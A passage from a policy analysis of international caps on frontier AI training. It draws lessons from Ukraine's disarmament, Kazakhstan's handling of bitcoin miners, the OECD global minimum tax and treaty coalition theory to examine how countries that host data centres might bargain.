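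The risk of attack also differs. Ukraine mainly wanted protection from Russia, which held the launch codes and was one of the three powers making promises. The UAE wants protection from Iran, not from the United States, which controls most of its chips and has its own reasons to defend the Abu Dhabi campus. An American promise to defend the campus would therefore be more believable than Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Data centres are also easier to attack than missile silos, and bombing one releases no radiation.

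Promises are easier to enforce when both sides deliver in instalments. A coalition could send chips every few months for as long as a host kept to the limit, much as Russia sent fuel rods while the warheads moved. Air defence is harder to divide up, but a host could ask for interceptors on its own soil before it signed. A host that accepted a cap would also keep its chips. Provided it could operate them without the foreign companies, it could threaten to resume large training runs if the coalition broke its word. Ukraine lost that kind of leverage when the last trainload of warheads left, and a host would lose it under the withdrawal terms in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

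The comparison fails most clearly on money. Ukraine's warheads earned nothing and would have cost billions to maintain, and the country was short of cash and deep in debt to Russia. A data centre earns income, and the Gulf states have little need of debt relief. In March 1994 the United States planned to give Ukraine $700 million, including general economic aid. Russian debt relief brought the total to at most $1.2 billion, or roughly $2.7 billion in today's prices, not counting the fuel. The chips in one 200-megawatt data centre cost about $6 billion, so buying out a single large AI site could cost more than Ukraine received for the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. A coalition would do better to let the site keep serving users and pay the host only for the frontier training it gave up.

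## Kazakhstan and bitcoin mining: what happened when a ban moved computing abroad

Much of Kazakhstan's bitcoin mining arrived because China banned mining in 2021. Kazakhstan's share of the industry doubled between June and August of that year. Ukraine, by contrast, bargained over weapons that were already on its soil when it became independent.

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, which gets harder as more machines join. A coin is worth the same wherever it is mined, so the miners with the cheapest electricity make the most money, and many will move abroad for cheaper power.

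### Where the machines went

China had about three-quarters of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019. Its share had fallen to 46% by April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*), so the industry was spreading out before the ban. The Chinese government announced its crackdown in May, and provinces closed mining sites in June. The world's hashrate, the total number of guesses per second, fell by 38% that month. This was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off at almost the same time (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*).

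The country shares come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group. The table takes them from the centre's reports and from two articles that quote its figures, one in The Cryptonomist and the other McGregor (2021), *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*. A dash marks a month for which these sources give no figure.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
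|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| May 2021 | 44% | 17% | – |
| June 2021 | 34% | 21.8% | 8.8% |
| July 2021 | 0% | 35% | – |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | – | – |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

Kazakhstan's mining capacity rose from about 11 exahashes per second (1 EH/s is 10¹⁸ guesses a second) in June to 22 in August, and the United States' rose from 26 to 43. Machines moved from China account for only part of these increases. American mining had been growing faster than the rest of the network since January, and some of the new machines would have come straight from the manufacturers.

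The bitcoin network's total computing power, or hashrate, soon recovered. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on 27 June 2021 and 194 EH/s on 21 December, close to the level before the ban. By February 2022 the hashrate had reached a record 248 EH/s. A ban covering nearly half of the industry therefore reduced the world total for about half a year.

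### Miners who hid their location

Most miners belong to a pool, a group that combines its members' computing power and divides the coins. The Cambridge researchers asked pools which countries their members' internet addresses were in, and treated the answers as a sample of the whole network. Only three or four pools took part at any time. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, these pools together had 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and pools formerly headquartered in China dominated the sample.

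A miner can disguise its location by routing its traffic through a server in another country. The extra delay normally costs the miner money by reducing its chance of earning coins, but after the ban many Chinese miners had good reason to accept that cost. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9% of the world's mining, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

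China's jump from zero to 22% in September is misleading, because nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners had kept mining in secret behind foreign addresses and went back to Chinese ones once they felt safe. The miners used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites to avoid the authorities.

Some of the growth in other countries that summer may have come from miners in China hiding their location, but Kazakhstan's electricity use confirms that much of its growth was real. The national grid operator, KEGOC, reported that power consumption rose 11.8%, or about 1,500 megawatts, in the first nine months of 2021, according to Blockworks. Mining machines of that period used roughly 30 to 100 watts for each trillion guesses a second, so 22 EH/s would have needed between 0.7 and 2.2 gigawatts.

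The Cambridge series ends in January 2022. Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, separately estimated China's share of the world's mining at 14% in October 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). The report attributed China's comeback to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some energy-rich provinces. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts the share at 12.2% in mid-2026, five years after China banned mining completely.

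### Kazakhstan's own restrictions

Kazakhstan had been trying to attract bitcoin miners since 2019 with cheap coal power and hundreds of millions of dollars in public investment. In October 2021 a government report estimated that mining could bring in $1.5 billion in taxes over five years.

By then the country was short of electricity. Demand normally grew by 1% or 2% a year, but the deputy energy minister said mining had raised it by 8% in 2021. Rolling blackouts had begun in July, and a Russian state-controlled company exported power to Kazakhstan for the winter. Officials mainly blamed unregistered miners, who they thought might be using twice as much electricity as registered ones. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained in November that Kazakhstan was second in the world for bitcoin mining but saw practically no financial return, as McGregor reported. The energy minister proposed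 a national ceiling on electricity for new miners, according to Forkast.

In January 2022 protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan, and the authorities shut down the internet for a week, cutting miners off from their pools. The grid operator, KEGOC, then cancelled all planned electricity supply to miners from 24 to 31 January, according to a memo quoted in CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). Even so, Kazakhstan's average hashrate that month was only 9% below its October peak of 27 EH/s.

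More lasting rules followed. Under a law passed in June 2021, miners paid 1 tenge (about 0.23 US cents) per kilowatt-hour from the start of 2022 (PwC, *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan*). A new registry already listed 146 companies (The Block, *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*). Tokayev said in February 2022 that the state did not oppose legal mining, provided miners had licences, paid adequate electricity tariffs and declared their income (Qazaq Green, 2022).

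Licensing became compulsory for miners in April 2023. KPMG (2023) describes two kinds of licence, one for companies that have a mining data centre and one for those that own only the machines. The licensing law also required miners to sell at least 50% of their coins in 2024, and 75% from 2025, through exchanges licensed in Astana's financial centre.

By mid-2026 Kazakhstan's hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s, while the world's had grown fivefold since January 2022. Philpot attributes the country's decline to electricity rationing, the compulsory coin sales and a crackdown on illegal miners. Low bitcoin prices were also making older machines unprofitable everywhere.

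In 2025 the government relaxed some of its rules, dropping the compulsory sales and allowing mining in shipping containers, according to Караван's *Сколько налогов заплатили майнеры в Казахстане за прошлый год* (2026). The 76 licensed miners now pay 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour. Mining taxes came to 22.4 billion tenge in 2025, or about $50 million at the exchange rate of September 2026, compared with the $300 million a year that the 2021 forecast implied.

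Since July 2026, large miners have also been able to get electricity at regulated prices if they give the state part of their coins. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Nakispekova, 2026) reports that each must own a data centre of at least 150 megawatts at a single address. The quota is 300 megawatts, enough for two sites of that minimum size.

Kazakhstan restricted mining because homes and factories were losing power and the government was earning little from it, not to help China enforce its ban. It eased the rules when it wanted more investment. A country outside a training limit might restrict AI data centres for similar reasons, but those restrictions would depend on its electricity supply and tax revenue, and it could lift them when the coalition most needed them.

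Kazakhstan's registry is more encouraging for a coalition. The country had a list of mining companies within months of the influx, and its licences distinguish the owner of the building from the owner of the machines, as a compute registry would have to. Malaysia still lacks comparable records for AI chips. A host can evidently build a registry quickly when it wants one for its own purposes. However, unregistered miners may have been using most of the electricity used for mining when Kazakhstan started its registry.

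### Whether AI training would move as easily

Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to relocate because each machine works alone, whereas frontier training needs thousands of chips working together. A miner can ship a few hundred machines to a shed with cheap power and an ordinary internet connection, and start earning again.

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier training | Effect on relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
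| Portability | Owners ship machines in small batches | Developers can send the model as files, but need a large cluster to receive it | Faster if chips are free abroad, otherwise slower |
| Networking | Ordinary internet connection | Very fast links among thousands of chips | Slower, and harder to hide |
| Cooling | Usually fans, in a shed or container | Increasingly liquid cooling, in purpose-built halls | Slower |
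| Build time | Weeks or months | Months at best, often years | Slower |
| Export licences | No comparable controls in 2021 | American licences for many destinations | Easier to stop |
| Owners | Many, some of them unregistered | Mostly a few very large companies | Easier to stop |

For a coalition, the most important differences between bitcoin mining and AI computing are ownership and export licences. The main makers of mining machines were Chinese companies that could sell abroad freely, and China's police had to look for many small operators. By contrast, the American government could give orders to the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and could refuse licences for new chips.

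Both advantages depend on American support for the limit. If China acted alone, as it did in 2021, it could stop its own developers, including those that rent chips in Malaysia, but not American ones.

Hiding would be harder for AI developers than for miners. China's underground miners survived partly by spreading out, but a frontier training run spread out in the same way would be very slow. This obstacle may shrink, because researchers have already trained modest models over ordinary internet connections. A government could also exempt itself from its own limit. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose by about 20% between March and June, and an analyst quoted by Philpot thinks the state was probably responsible. Inspectors of a training limit would therefore need access to government clusters as well as commercial ones.

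Cheap electricity would also attract AI developers less than it attracted miners. At the earlier figures of $31,000 and 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, a chip that lasts five years costs $6,200 a year. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $530, or 8% of the combined cost. For a mining machine, the electricity can cost as much as the machine itself within two or three years. AI developers have more reason to look for places that can supply a lot of power soon, even at a higher price.

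AI data centres also need a reliable power supply. Luxor's chief operating officer told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when electricity is short, which AI sites cannot yet do. If the grid operator cut off the 200-megawatt site in the earlier example for eight days, as KEGOC did to miners, the chips would lose about $27 million of their value while idle. A government could threaten such a cutoff to enforce a limit, but if it cut off power because of shortages, developers would avoid the country.

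Kazakhstan now wants AI data centres too, but they are taking much longer to arrive than the bitcoin miners did. *Can Kazakhstan Power Its AI Ambitions?* (Madec, 2026) reports that the country's main site, near the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, was still under construction in August 2026. The target is 1 gigawatt by 2029 (*Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029*, 2026). Elsewhere, converting bitcoin mining sites could save time, since they already have land and a power connection. Listed bitcoin mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

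A training run could move much faster than a mining farm if a suitable cluster were already free abroad, because the developer would not have to ship any chips. The saved state of a run with a trillion parameters takes up about 16 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under four hours. The immediate risk of relocation therefore depends on how many chips in countries outside the limit are idle or doing less profitable work, and the announced campuses matter only later.

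If the United States stayed outside a training limit, developers would probably do what bitcoin miners did after China's ban and move whatever work they could to places that still allowed it. If the United States joined, far less training would move than the mining figures suggest, at least until other suppliers could provide advanced chips.

In either case, a coalition could not rely on power shortages in host states to stop the training. KEGOC decided to cut off Kazakhstan's miners about seven months after China closed its mining sites. The 200-megawatt site could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about five months.

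## The global minimum tax: how states that compete for foreign investment accepted a common limit

Bitcoin miners could escape China's mining ban by moving abroad. In October 2021, a few months after the ban, 136 countries and territories agreed to require large multinationals to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. That limit is harder to escape by moving. Many of the governments that signed had spent decades attracting foreign companies with lower rates.

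The talks took place in a forum run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, applies to companies with annual revenue above €750 million. At the time of the talks, Ireland taxed company profits at 12.5% and Hungary at 9%, according to The Vibes' *OECD hails major victory as global tax holdouts join reform*. A low rate can raise more money than a high one if it attracts enough companies, and a common minimum threatened that advantage. The Irish finance department expected the country to lose up to €2 billion a year from the whole agreement, which also included a plan to move some taxing rights to the countries where customers live.

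### Who collects the missing tax

If a company earns a profit of 100 in a host country that taxes it at 5%, it pays 5, which is 10 less than the 15% minimum requires. Bloomberg Tax's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains the three rules that determine who can collect the missing 10. The host can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If the host doesn't, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can. If neither does, other countries where the company has related businesses can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

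| Situation | Host collects | Other countries collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No international agreement | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Host has no top-up, parent country collects | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Neither has a top-up, other countries use the backstop | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Host has its own top-up | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Once enough other countries have adopted these rules, the company pays 15 whatever the host does. The low rate no longer attracts it, and a host that stays out gives up 10 to foreign treasuries. The rules work without the host's signature as long as the company has its headquarters or some of its business in a country that takes part.

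The example leaves out a deduction based on a company's payroll and physical assets in the host country. The deduction exempts some profit from the top-up, so a company owes less on profit from a factory or a data centre than on the same profit from an office that exists mainly on paper.

### The last countries to sign in 2021

In July 2021, 130 countries backed an outline of the agreement. According to the accounting firm EY, nine did not: three EU members (Ireland, Hungary and Estonia), two Caribbean states (Barbados and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines), and Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and Sri Lanka. Ireland and Estonia joined on 7 October and Hungary the next day, just before the final announcement.

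Ireland had objected to the outline's wording, "at least 15%", because it left room for a higher rate. The final agreement set the rate at 15%, as EY's *136 Inclusive Framework countries support global tax agreement* (2021) notes. Ireland could also keep its 12.5% rate for companies below the revenue threshold. The other governments gave up little by changing the wording. If an AI host with the same concern asked for a fixed compute cap, a coalition would find that harder to grant, because the cap has to fall as training methods improve.

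Hungary kept its 9% headline rate and told the public that it had won a ten-year transition for a special rate. Its finance minister also spoke of a "targeted solution" for collecting the tax, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement at OECD on a comprehensive reform of international corporate taxation*. Hungary bargained again when the European Union needed a unanimous vote to write the agreement into its law. It vetoed the law in June 2022 and dropped the veto that December in a wider deal in which the other members agreed to withhold €6.3 billion of its EU funding instead of €7.5 billion.

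The minimum tax posed an unusual problem for Estonia, which taxes profits only when a company pays them out to shareholders. A company that reinvested everything would have appeared to pay no tax. The final agreement gave such companies four years to pay out the profits before owing a top-up tax. EU law later let Estonia postpone the rules until 2030, according to the accounting firm MHA.

All three holdouts gained something by waiting, and Hungary did so twice. They won more time and some exceptions, but they did not get the 15% rate lowered. Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, was therefore too harsh when it said that tax havens had written the deal.

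### The states that stayed out, and the UAE

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not sign. Pakistan was not among the nine countries that had refused in July, so it must have changed its position. Refusing did not protect low-taxed companies in these countries. If a French company's Nigerian subsidiary paid less than the minimum, France could collect the difference. Kenya and Nigeria have since passed their own 15% minimum taxes.

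The UAE signed the minimum tax agreement in 2021, when it had no general tax on company profits. It introduced one at 9% in 2023, and in January 2025 it added a domestic top-up tax that brings large multinationals' rate to 15%. The top-up raises revenue at home, but the UAE did not adopt the rules for taxing companies' under-taxed profits in other countries, leaving that enforcement to other governments.

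Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Malaysia introduced domestic top-up taxes for the same year. When neighbours adopt a tax together, none has to fear that the others will undercut it. A coalition seeking a training limit could likewise try to have the UAE and Saudi Arabia sign on the same day.

### Revenue for low-tax countries

The tax has so far benefited many of the countries that feared it. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Irish officials had forecast a loss, but they assumed that the plan to move taxing rights would also take effect, which it has not.

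Guernsey, a British Crown dependency in the English Channel, now expects about £250 million from the first three years of the minimum tax, up from an earlier estimate of £120 million (Guernsey Press, *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026)). Its treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax (reported in Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026)). A company that owed 15% in most other places too would gain little by moving.

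This gain may not last. Parkinson expects receipts to fall after two or three years as companies change how they operate. An Oxford tax specialist quoted by Speck thinks companies are waiting to see how the rules work before deciding what to do.

### How the United States got its exemption

American officials had led the negotiations under Joe Biden, but Congress never adopted the tax. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. In his memorandum, *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (Federal Register, 2025), he also told the Treasury to draw up options for retaliating against foreign taxes that fell disproportionately on American companies.

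On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a bill containing such a measure, section 899. It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries that used the backstop, by 5 percentage points in the first year and 5 more each year after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026) shows that a foreign shareholder who paid 15% on American dividends under a tax treaty could eventually have paid 50%. The measure would also have hurt the United States by driving away foreign investment, and official forecasts to 2034 showed it reducing tax revenue towards the end of that period.

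The threat worked anyway. On 28 June, 37 days after the House vote, the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large rich democracies, accepted that American companies should be exempt from both the parent-country rule and the backstop. The G7 statement (2025) called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to this understanding. Congress left section 899 out of the final law.

The rest of the OECD forum still had to agree, because it decides by consensus. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD’s ‘Side-by-Side’ Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries* (2025) reports that China called an exemption for one country a violation of fair competition, and that New Zealand defended each country's right to tax income earned on its soil. Germany, France, Italy and the UK had accepted the idea in the G7, but now asked for more economic analysis. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Countries Rework Minimum Tax to Appease US as Concerns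 Mount* (2025), India wanted negotiators to accommodate other countries' concerns as well, and Brazil said that exempting only American companies would be legally and politically unfeasible.

Estonia went furthest in opposing the exemption for the United States. It wanted the same treatment, arguing that it had little to gain from the tax and would face a heavy administrative burden, the accounting firm Eide Bailly (2025) reported. On 10 December 2025 it formally blocked the exemption (Pinner, *Estonia Blocks OECD Adopting US' Global Min. Tax Exemption*, 2025). Eight days later Estonia and Czechia dropped their opposition, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia, Czechia Drop Opposition to Revised Minimum Tax Deal* (2025). The forum adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026.

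### What the exemption changed

Under the final text, any country can apply for the exemption if it meets certain conditions. These include a company tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax on companies' foreign profits (Wolters Kluwer, *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*). So far only the United States has qualified. The OECD expects a "handful" of others to seek a narrower exemption for their companies' domestic profits (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD Expects Requests for US-Like Exemption From Global Tax*, 2026). Hungary and Ireland could not qualify for either exemption at their present tax rates.

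Host countries kept the right to charge American companies a domestic top-up. If a host gave this up, the missing tax would no longer go to other members of the agreement, but the United States would still collect some of it. Its own minimum tax on foreign profits is now about 12.6%, less a credit for 90% of the tax paid abroad. In the earlier example, an American company that paid 5 to the host would owe Washington:

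12.6 − (0.9 × 5) = 8.1

The company would pay 13.1 in total, instead of 15 if the host charged the full minimum. The host would give up 10 to save the company 1.9, which is a poor way to attract investment. Some companies would save more, because the American tax averages foreign profits across countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. Wolters Kluwer's analysis is right that hosts now have less reason to adopt the top-up, but many still have enough reason to adopt it.

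The same package also made it easier for hosts to compete through tax credits for real investment or production. These credits can reach 5.5% of a company's payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets, whichever is larger, without triggering a top-up elsewhere. This could matter a great deal for data centres. Suppose a local subsidiary owns the $6 billion of chips in the 200-megawatt site from the earlier example, writes them off evenly over five years and makes a yearly profit of $500 million. At a 15% rate, it owes $75 million in tax. Depreciation is $1.2 billion a year, so the host could return $66 million in credits, leaving the subsidiary to pay $9 million.

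The agreement has survived all this. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reported in September 2026 that Trump had dropped the threat of retaliation and that several other countries had gone ahead with the tax. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the outcome flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The members will review the effects by 2029.

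### A training cap that applies to companies abroad

A training cap could have much the same structure. The host could enforce it first, through its own laws. If the host refused, the AI company's home state could order the company to obey the cap wherever it operated. Third countries could act as the backstop by refusing to buy services that use models trained in breach of the cap, as some of the draft agreements propose.

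An order from the companies' home state would matter most. If the United States enforced a cap on American companies everywhere, a host country that refused to sign the agreement could not keep those companies' largest training runs, just as a tax haven can no longer offer a multinational a very low tax bill.

However, the tax gives hosts a reason to join that a training cap does not. A host that adopts the top-up collects 10 that would otherwise go abroad, whereas a training cap raises no revenue because the training run doesn't happen. A coalition would have to create a reward. It could, for instance, charge developers a fee for inspecting large permitted runs and let the host keep the fee if it ran a competent inspectorate. Otherwise, the developer's home state would do the inspections and collect the fee.

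### If a great power exempts itself

The tax agreement already covered much of the world economy when Washington demanded its exemption, and the EU, the UK, Australia and South Korea had written the backstop into law. They still agreed to stop using it on American companies. Middle powers that hope to bring the United States into a training limit by restricting its AI services might also back down under American pressure. Washington had to pass a bill through one chamber of Congress to make its tax threat believable, but it could simply withhold export licences from a country that depends on American chips, as it already can with the UAE.

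The US government would also have a ready legal argument. In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, Scott Bessent says the tax deal recognises American sovereignty over the worldwide operations of American companies, and other countries' sovereignty over business within their borders. The same principle would still let a host country cap American AI training runs on its own soil, though few hosts would dare to do so if the US government objected.

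An exemption would probably damage a training limit more than it has damaged the tax. Low-tax countries stayed in the tax agreement partly because the top-up earned them money, including from American companies. Countries that host AI data centres would be giving up business, and would have little reason to keep to the limit once American developers were free of it. Estonia demanded equal treatment over a tax that it had not yet begun to apply. India would surely do the same over a training limit, given its memories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would be much harder to overrule. Offering the exemption to any country that met set conditions would not help much if only one or two could meet them, because the others would notice that.

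### Collecting tax late and stopping training in time

A government can collect tax long after a company has earned the profit. Companies had until mid-2026 to file their first minimum-tax returns, for 2024. If a country finds a mistake, it can send another bill, with interest. In the 18 months between the end of 2024 and that deadline, the 200-megawatt site could have finished three training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps. A fine would not undo those runs, and the developer could copy the finished models to another country within hours.

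The tax also works despite some evasion. If a tenth of Guernsey's multinationals leave, the island still collects from the rest. A training limit might fail if a single developer built the system the limit was supposed to prevent.

These differences make the host's help more important for a training cap than for the tax. A parent country can calculate a top-up tax from company accounts without visiting the host. To stop a training run in time, a government needs to know what the chips are doing during the run. Washington could get this information from American cloud companies, but it would need the host to let inspectors into clusters that no American company runs.

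## How host states change the bargaining

A coalition would need a host's help to inspect clusters that no American company runs, and the host would want something in return. How much it asks for depends on what it would lose by joining and risk by refusing.

### When joining pays

Suppose a host earns V a year from computing that the limit permits, and T from training that the limit would ban. If it joins, it keeps V. If it refuses, it keeps both, but there is a chance q that the coalition's response costs it everything. Its expected income from refusing is (1 − q) × (V + T), so joining pays if:

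q ≥ T ÷ (V + T)

If V is $3.5 billion and T is $1.5 billion, the host should join once it puts the chance of losing everything at 30% or more. A side payment of $0.5 billion a year would reduce its loss from joining to $1 billion and the threshold to 20%.

The total of $5 billion is close to what a 200-megawatt site could earn. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, which is about $4.8 billion a year for a site twice that size. Most of the money goes to the owner of the chips, though, and the host gets only rent, taxes and electricity sales. If the host's share were a tenth, the threshold would still be 30%, because V and T would shrink by the same proportion, but $150 million a year would replace all the training income the host lost.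 A coalition that based side payments on the site's turnover would pay the host ten times too much. The chip owner would bear the rest of the loss and would have good reason to lobby against the limit.

Other assumptions change the threshold a great deal.

| Change to the example | Chance of losing everything at which joining pays |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Side payment of $0.5 billion a year | 20% |
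| Refusal could cost at most half of the host's income | 60% |
| Developers leaving member states double T | 46% |
| Frontier training brings in $4.5 billion of the $5 billion | 90% |
| Four-fifths of T comes from companies that must obey the limit anyway | 8% |
| All of T comes from such companies | Any chance above zero |
| Joining carries a 50% risk of losing everything, because Washington opposes the limit | 65% |

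Under an American-led limit, nearly all of the UAE's T would come from companies that must obey the limit anyway, so the UAE would gain almost nothing by refusing to join. If the United States opposed the limit, the UAE would risk American retaliation by joining, and the coalition would have to convince it that refusing was more dangerous.

Countries become harder to recruit as others join, because each new member loses some training business to the countries still outside, which raises T for them. A coalition without the United States could therefore find its fifth host harder to persuade than its first.

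The calculation leaves out fear of AI itself. A government that expected frontier training to end in disaster might join at a loss, but only if it thought its own refusal would make the disaster more likely. A small host could easily conclude that the outcome depended on the United States and China.

### What installed capacity is worth

Many governments expect data centres to give them influence as well as income. Brookings warns against American reliance on foreign sites and compares the risk with that of Taiwan's dominance in chip manufacturing, although it thinks AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing supply could do real harm if it could credibly take that supply offline.

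A host would have some leverage over the chip owner. If it shut down the 200-megawatt site, the owner would lose about $400 million a month in revenue and the host perhaps a tenth of that. The owner also could not replace the building quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes two years on average from approval to first operation.

But the comparison with oil gets weaker over time. An oil exporter that stops pumping can sell the oil later, whereas chips age even when idle. The host's share of world supply would also shrink unless it kept buying chips. The example site has about 1.2% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the total grew another 3.3-fold in a year and the site did not grow, its share would fall to less than 0.4%. The host would therefore need a steady supply of chips from the United States to keep its leverage over that country.

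A host would also need engineers, spare parts and, in the Gulf, protection from abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that any local copy of a model falls behind without the developer's updates, and most customers come through the foreign cloud company. Threatening a shutdown would therefore be a poor way to resist the limit as a whole. A host could still use the threat to resist a small demand, such as an intrusive inspection, because Washington might prefer to give way rather than lose the site.

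The exception is a site that the limit would ruin anyway. If nine-tenths of the site's income came from frontier training, the host would have little left to protect, so the threshold in the table rises to 90%. Hosts whose data centres mostly run inference have more to lose from a confrontation and should be easier to recruit.

### Leverage over Washington and leverage over a treaty

Washington would worry about losing computing services, while a coalition would worry that a host might allow or hide training above the cap. The host would therefore have a different kind of leverage over each, and a threat that influences one may have no effect on the other.

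| What the host does | Effect on the United States | Effect on the limit | What the host risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to sign | Small, if American companies obey the cap abroad | Leaves chips that no member controls outside the cap | New chips and trade |
| Signs but obstructs inspectors | Small | Members cannot rule out hidden training | Penalties for breaking its word |
| Shuts the site down | Users lose services and the owner loses income | Stops any training there | Its own income and future investors |
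| Seizes the chips | American companies lose their machines | Allows banned training, if the host can run them | Chips, software, repairs and its assets abroad |

A host government can most easily hurt an American cloud company by shutting down its data centre, but that would not trouble a coalition that wants less training. Seizing the chips would threaten the limit directly, though few hosts could keep a frontier cluster running alone. Refusing to sign is much safer for the host because it breaks no promise and the data centre keeps earning money. A sensible government would therefore try refusal first and probably never consider seizure.

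A host state's strongest leverage in treaty negotiations may be its ability to make verification cheaper. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, each of which might secretly resume development. The pause can hold as long as enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than either power gains from cooperating. Both powers keep adding chips during the pause, so each month a cheater could reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the weaker power would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than 6 if it cheated two years later.

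With these numbers, the two powers could sustain the pause for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent any agreement. The game leaves out host states and its figures are illustrative, but it suggests why the great powers might pay for a host's cooperation even if nobody had ever trained a frontier model there. If a few large hosts refused inspections, each power would have to monitor those sites through intelligence agencies, at greater cost and with less confidence.

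Hosts also affect how much computing power a rival could use. Gan calculates that if the weaker power had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Renting chips abroad could have a similar effect, so both powers would want to see the customer records of cloud companies in third countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, lists unusual increases in computing use among the warning signs that should trigger a slowdown. Neither the United States nor China could rely on that sign if the other could move the extra computing to Malaysia.

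Hosts could also make it harder to leave the agreement suddenly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that countries can defect more easily from an agreement that relies on verification alone than from one in which chips enforce the rules. A host could provide some of that enforcement by cutting power to a cluster if its foreign owner started a banned training run. At an American-run site, this would have some value to China only if China believed that the host would defy the United States, and hardly any host would do so at present.

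### Why large coalitions fall apart

No world government can make a sovereign state keep a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties their members would keep out of self-interest in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In one of his two models, countries choose whether to join and the members set the terms. In the other, countries face the same choices repeatedly. In both models, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the problem.

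For example, suppose there are ten countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 units but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. No country would restrain itself alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If two did, each would lose 5 and gain 4. If three did, each would lose 5 and gain 6, so the smallest worthwhile coalition has three members.

| Number of members | Net gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
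|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | No outsiders |

The coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would no longer benefit from restraint, and all three would lose their gain. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 6 as an outsider and would get only 3 as a member. All ten would be far better off in a full coalition, but each could then raise its gain from 15 to 18 by leaving. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* also finds a stable coalition of three countries under one set of assumptions.

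The obvious remedy is a treaty that takes effect only when all ten have joined and ends if anyone leaves. A country that refused would then get nothing, so it would prefer to join and get 15. Real treaties contain milder versions of this rule. The FAO study mentions a plant-protection agreement among 22 countries in Southeast Asia and the Pacific that ends automatically if membership falls below a minimum.

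The first of two difficulties is that countries might not believe the threat. If one country left, the other nine could each still gain 13 by carrying on, so they would be tempted to rewrite the rule. Barrett's second model excludes threats like this, which the members would renegotiate as soon as they had to carry them out.

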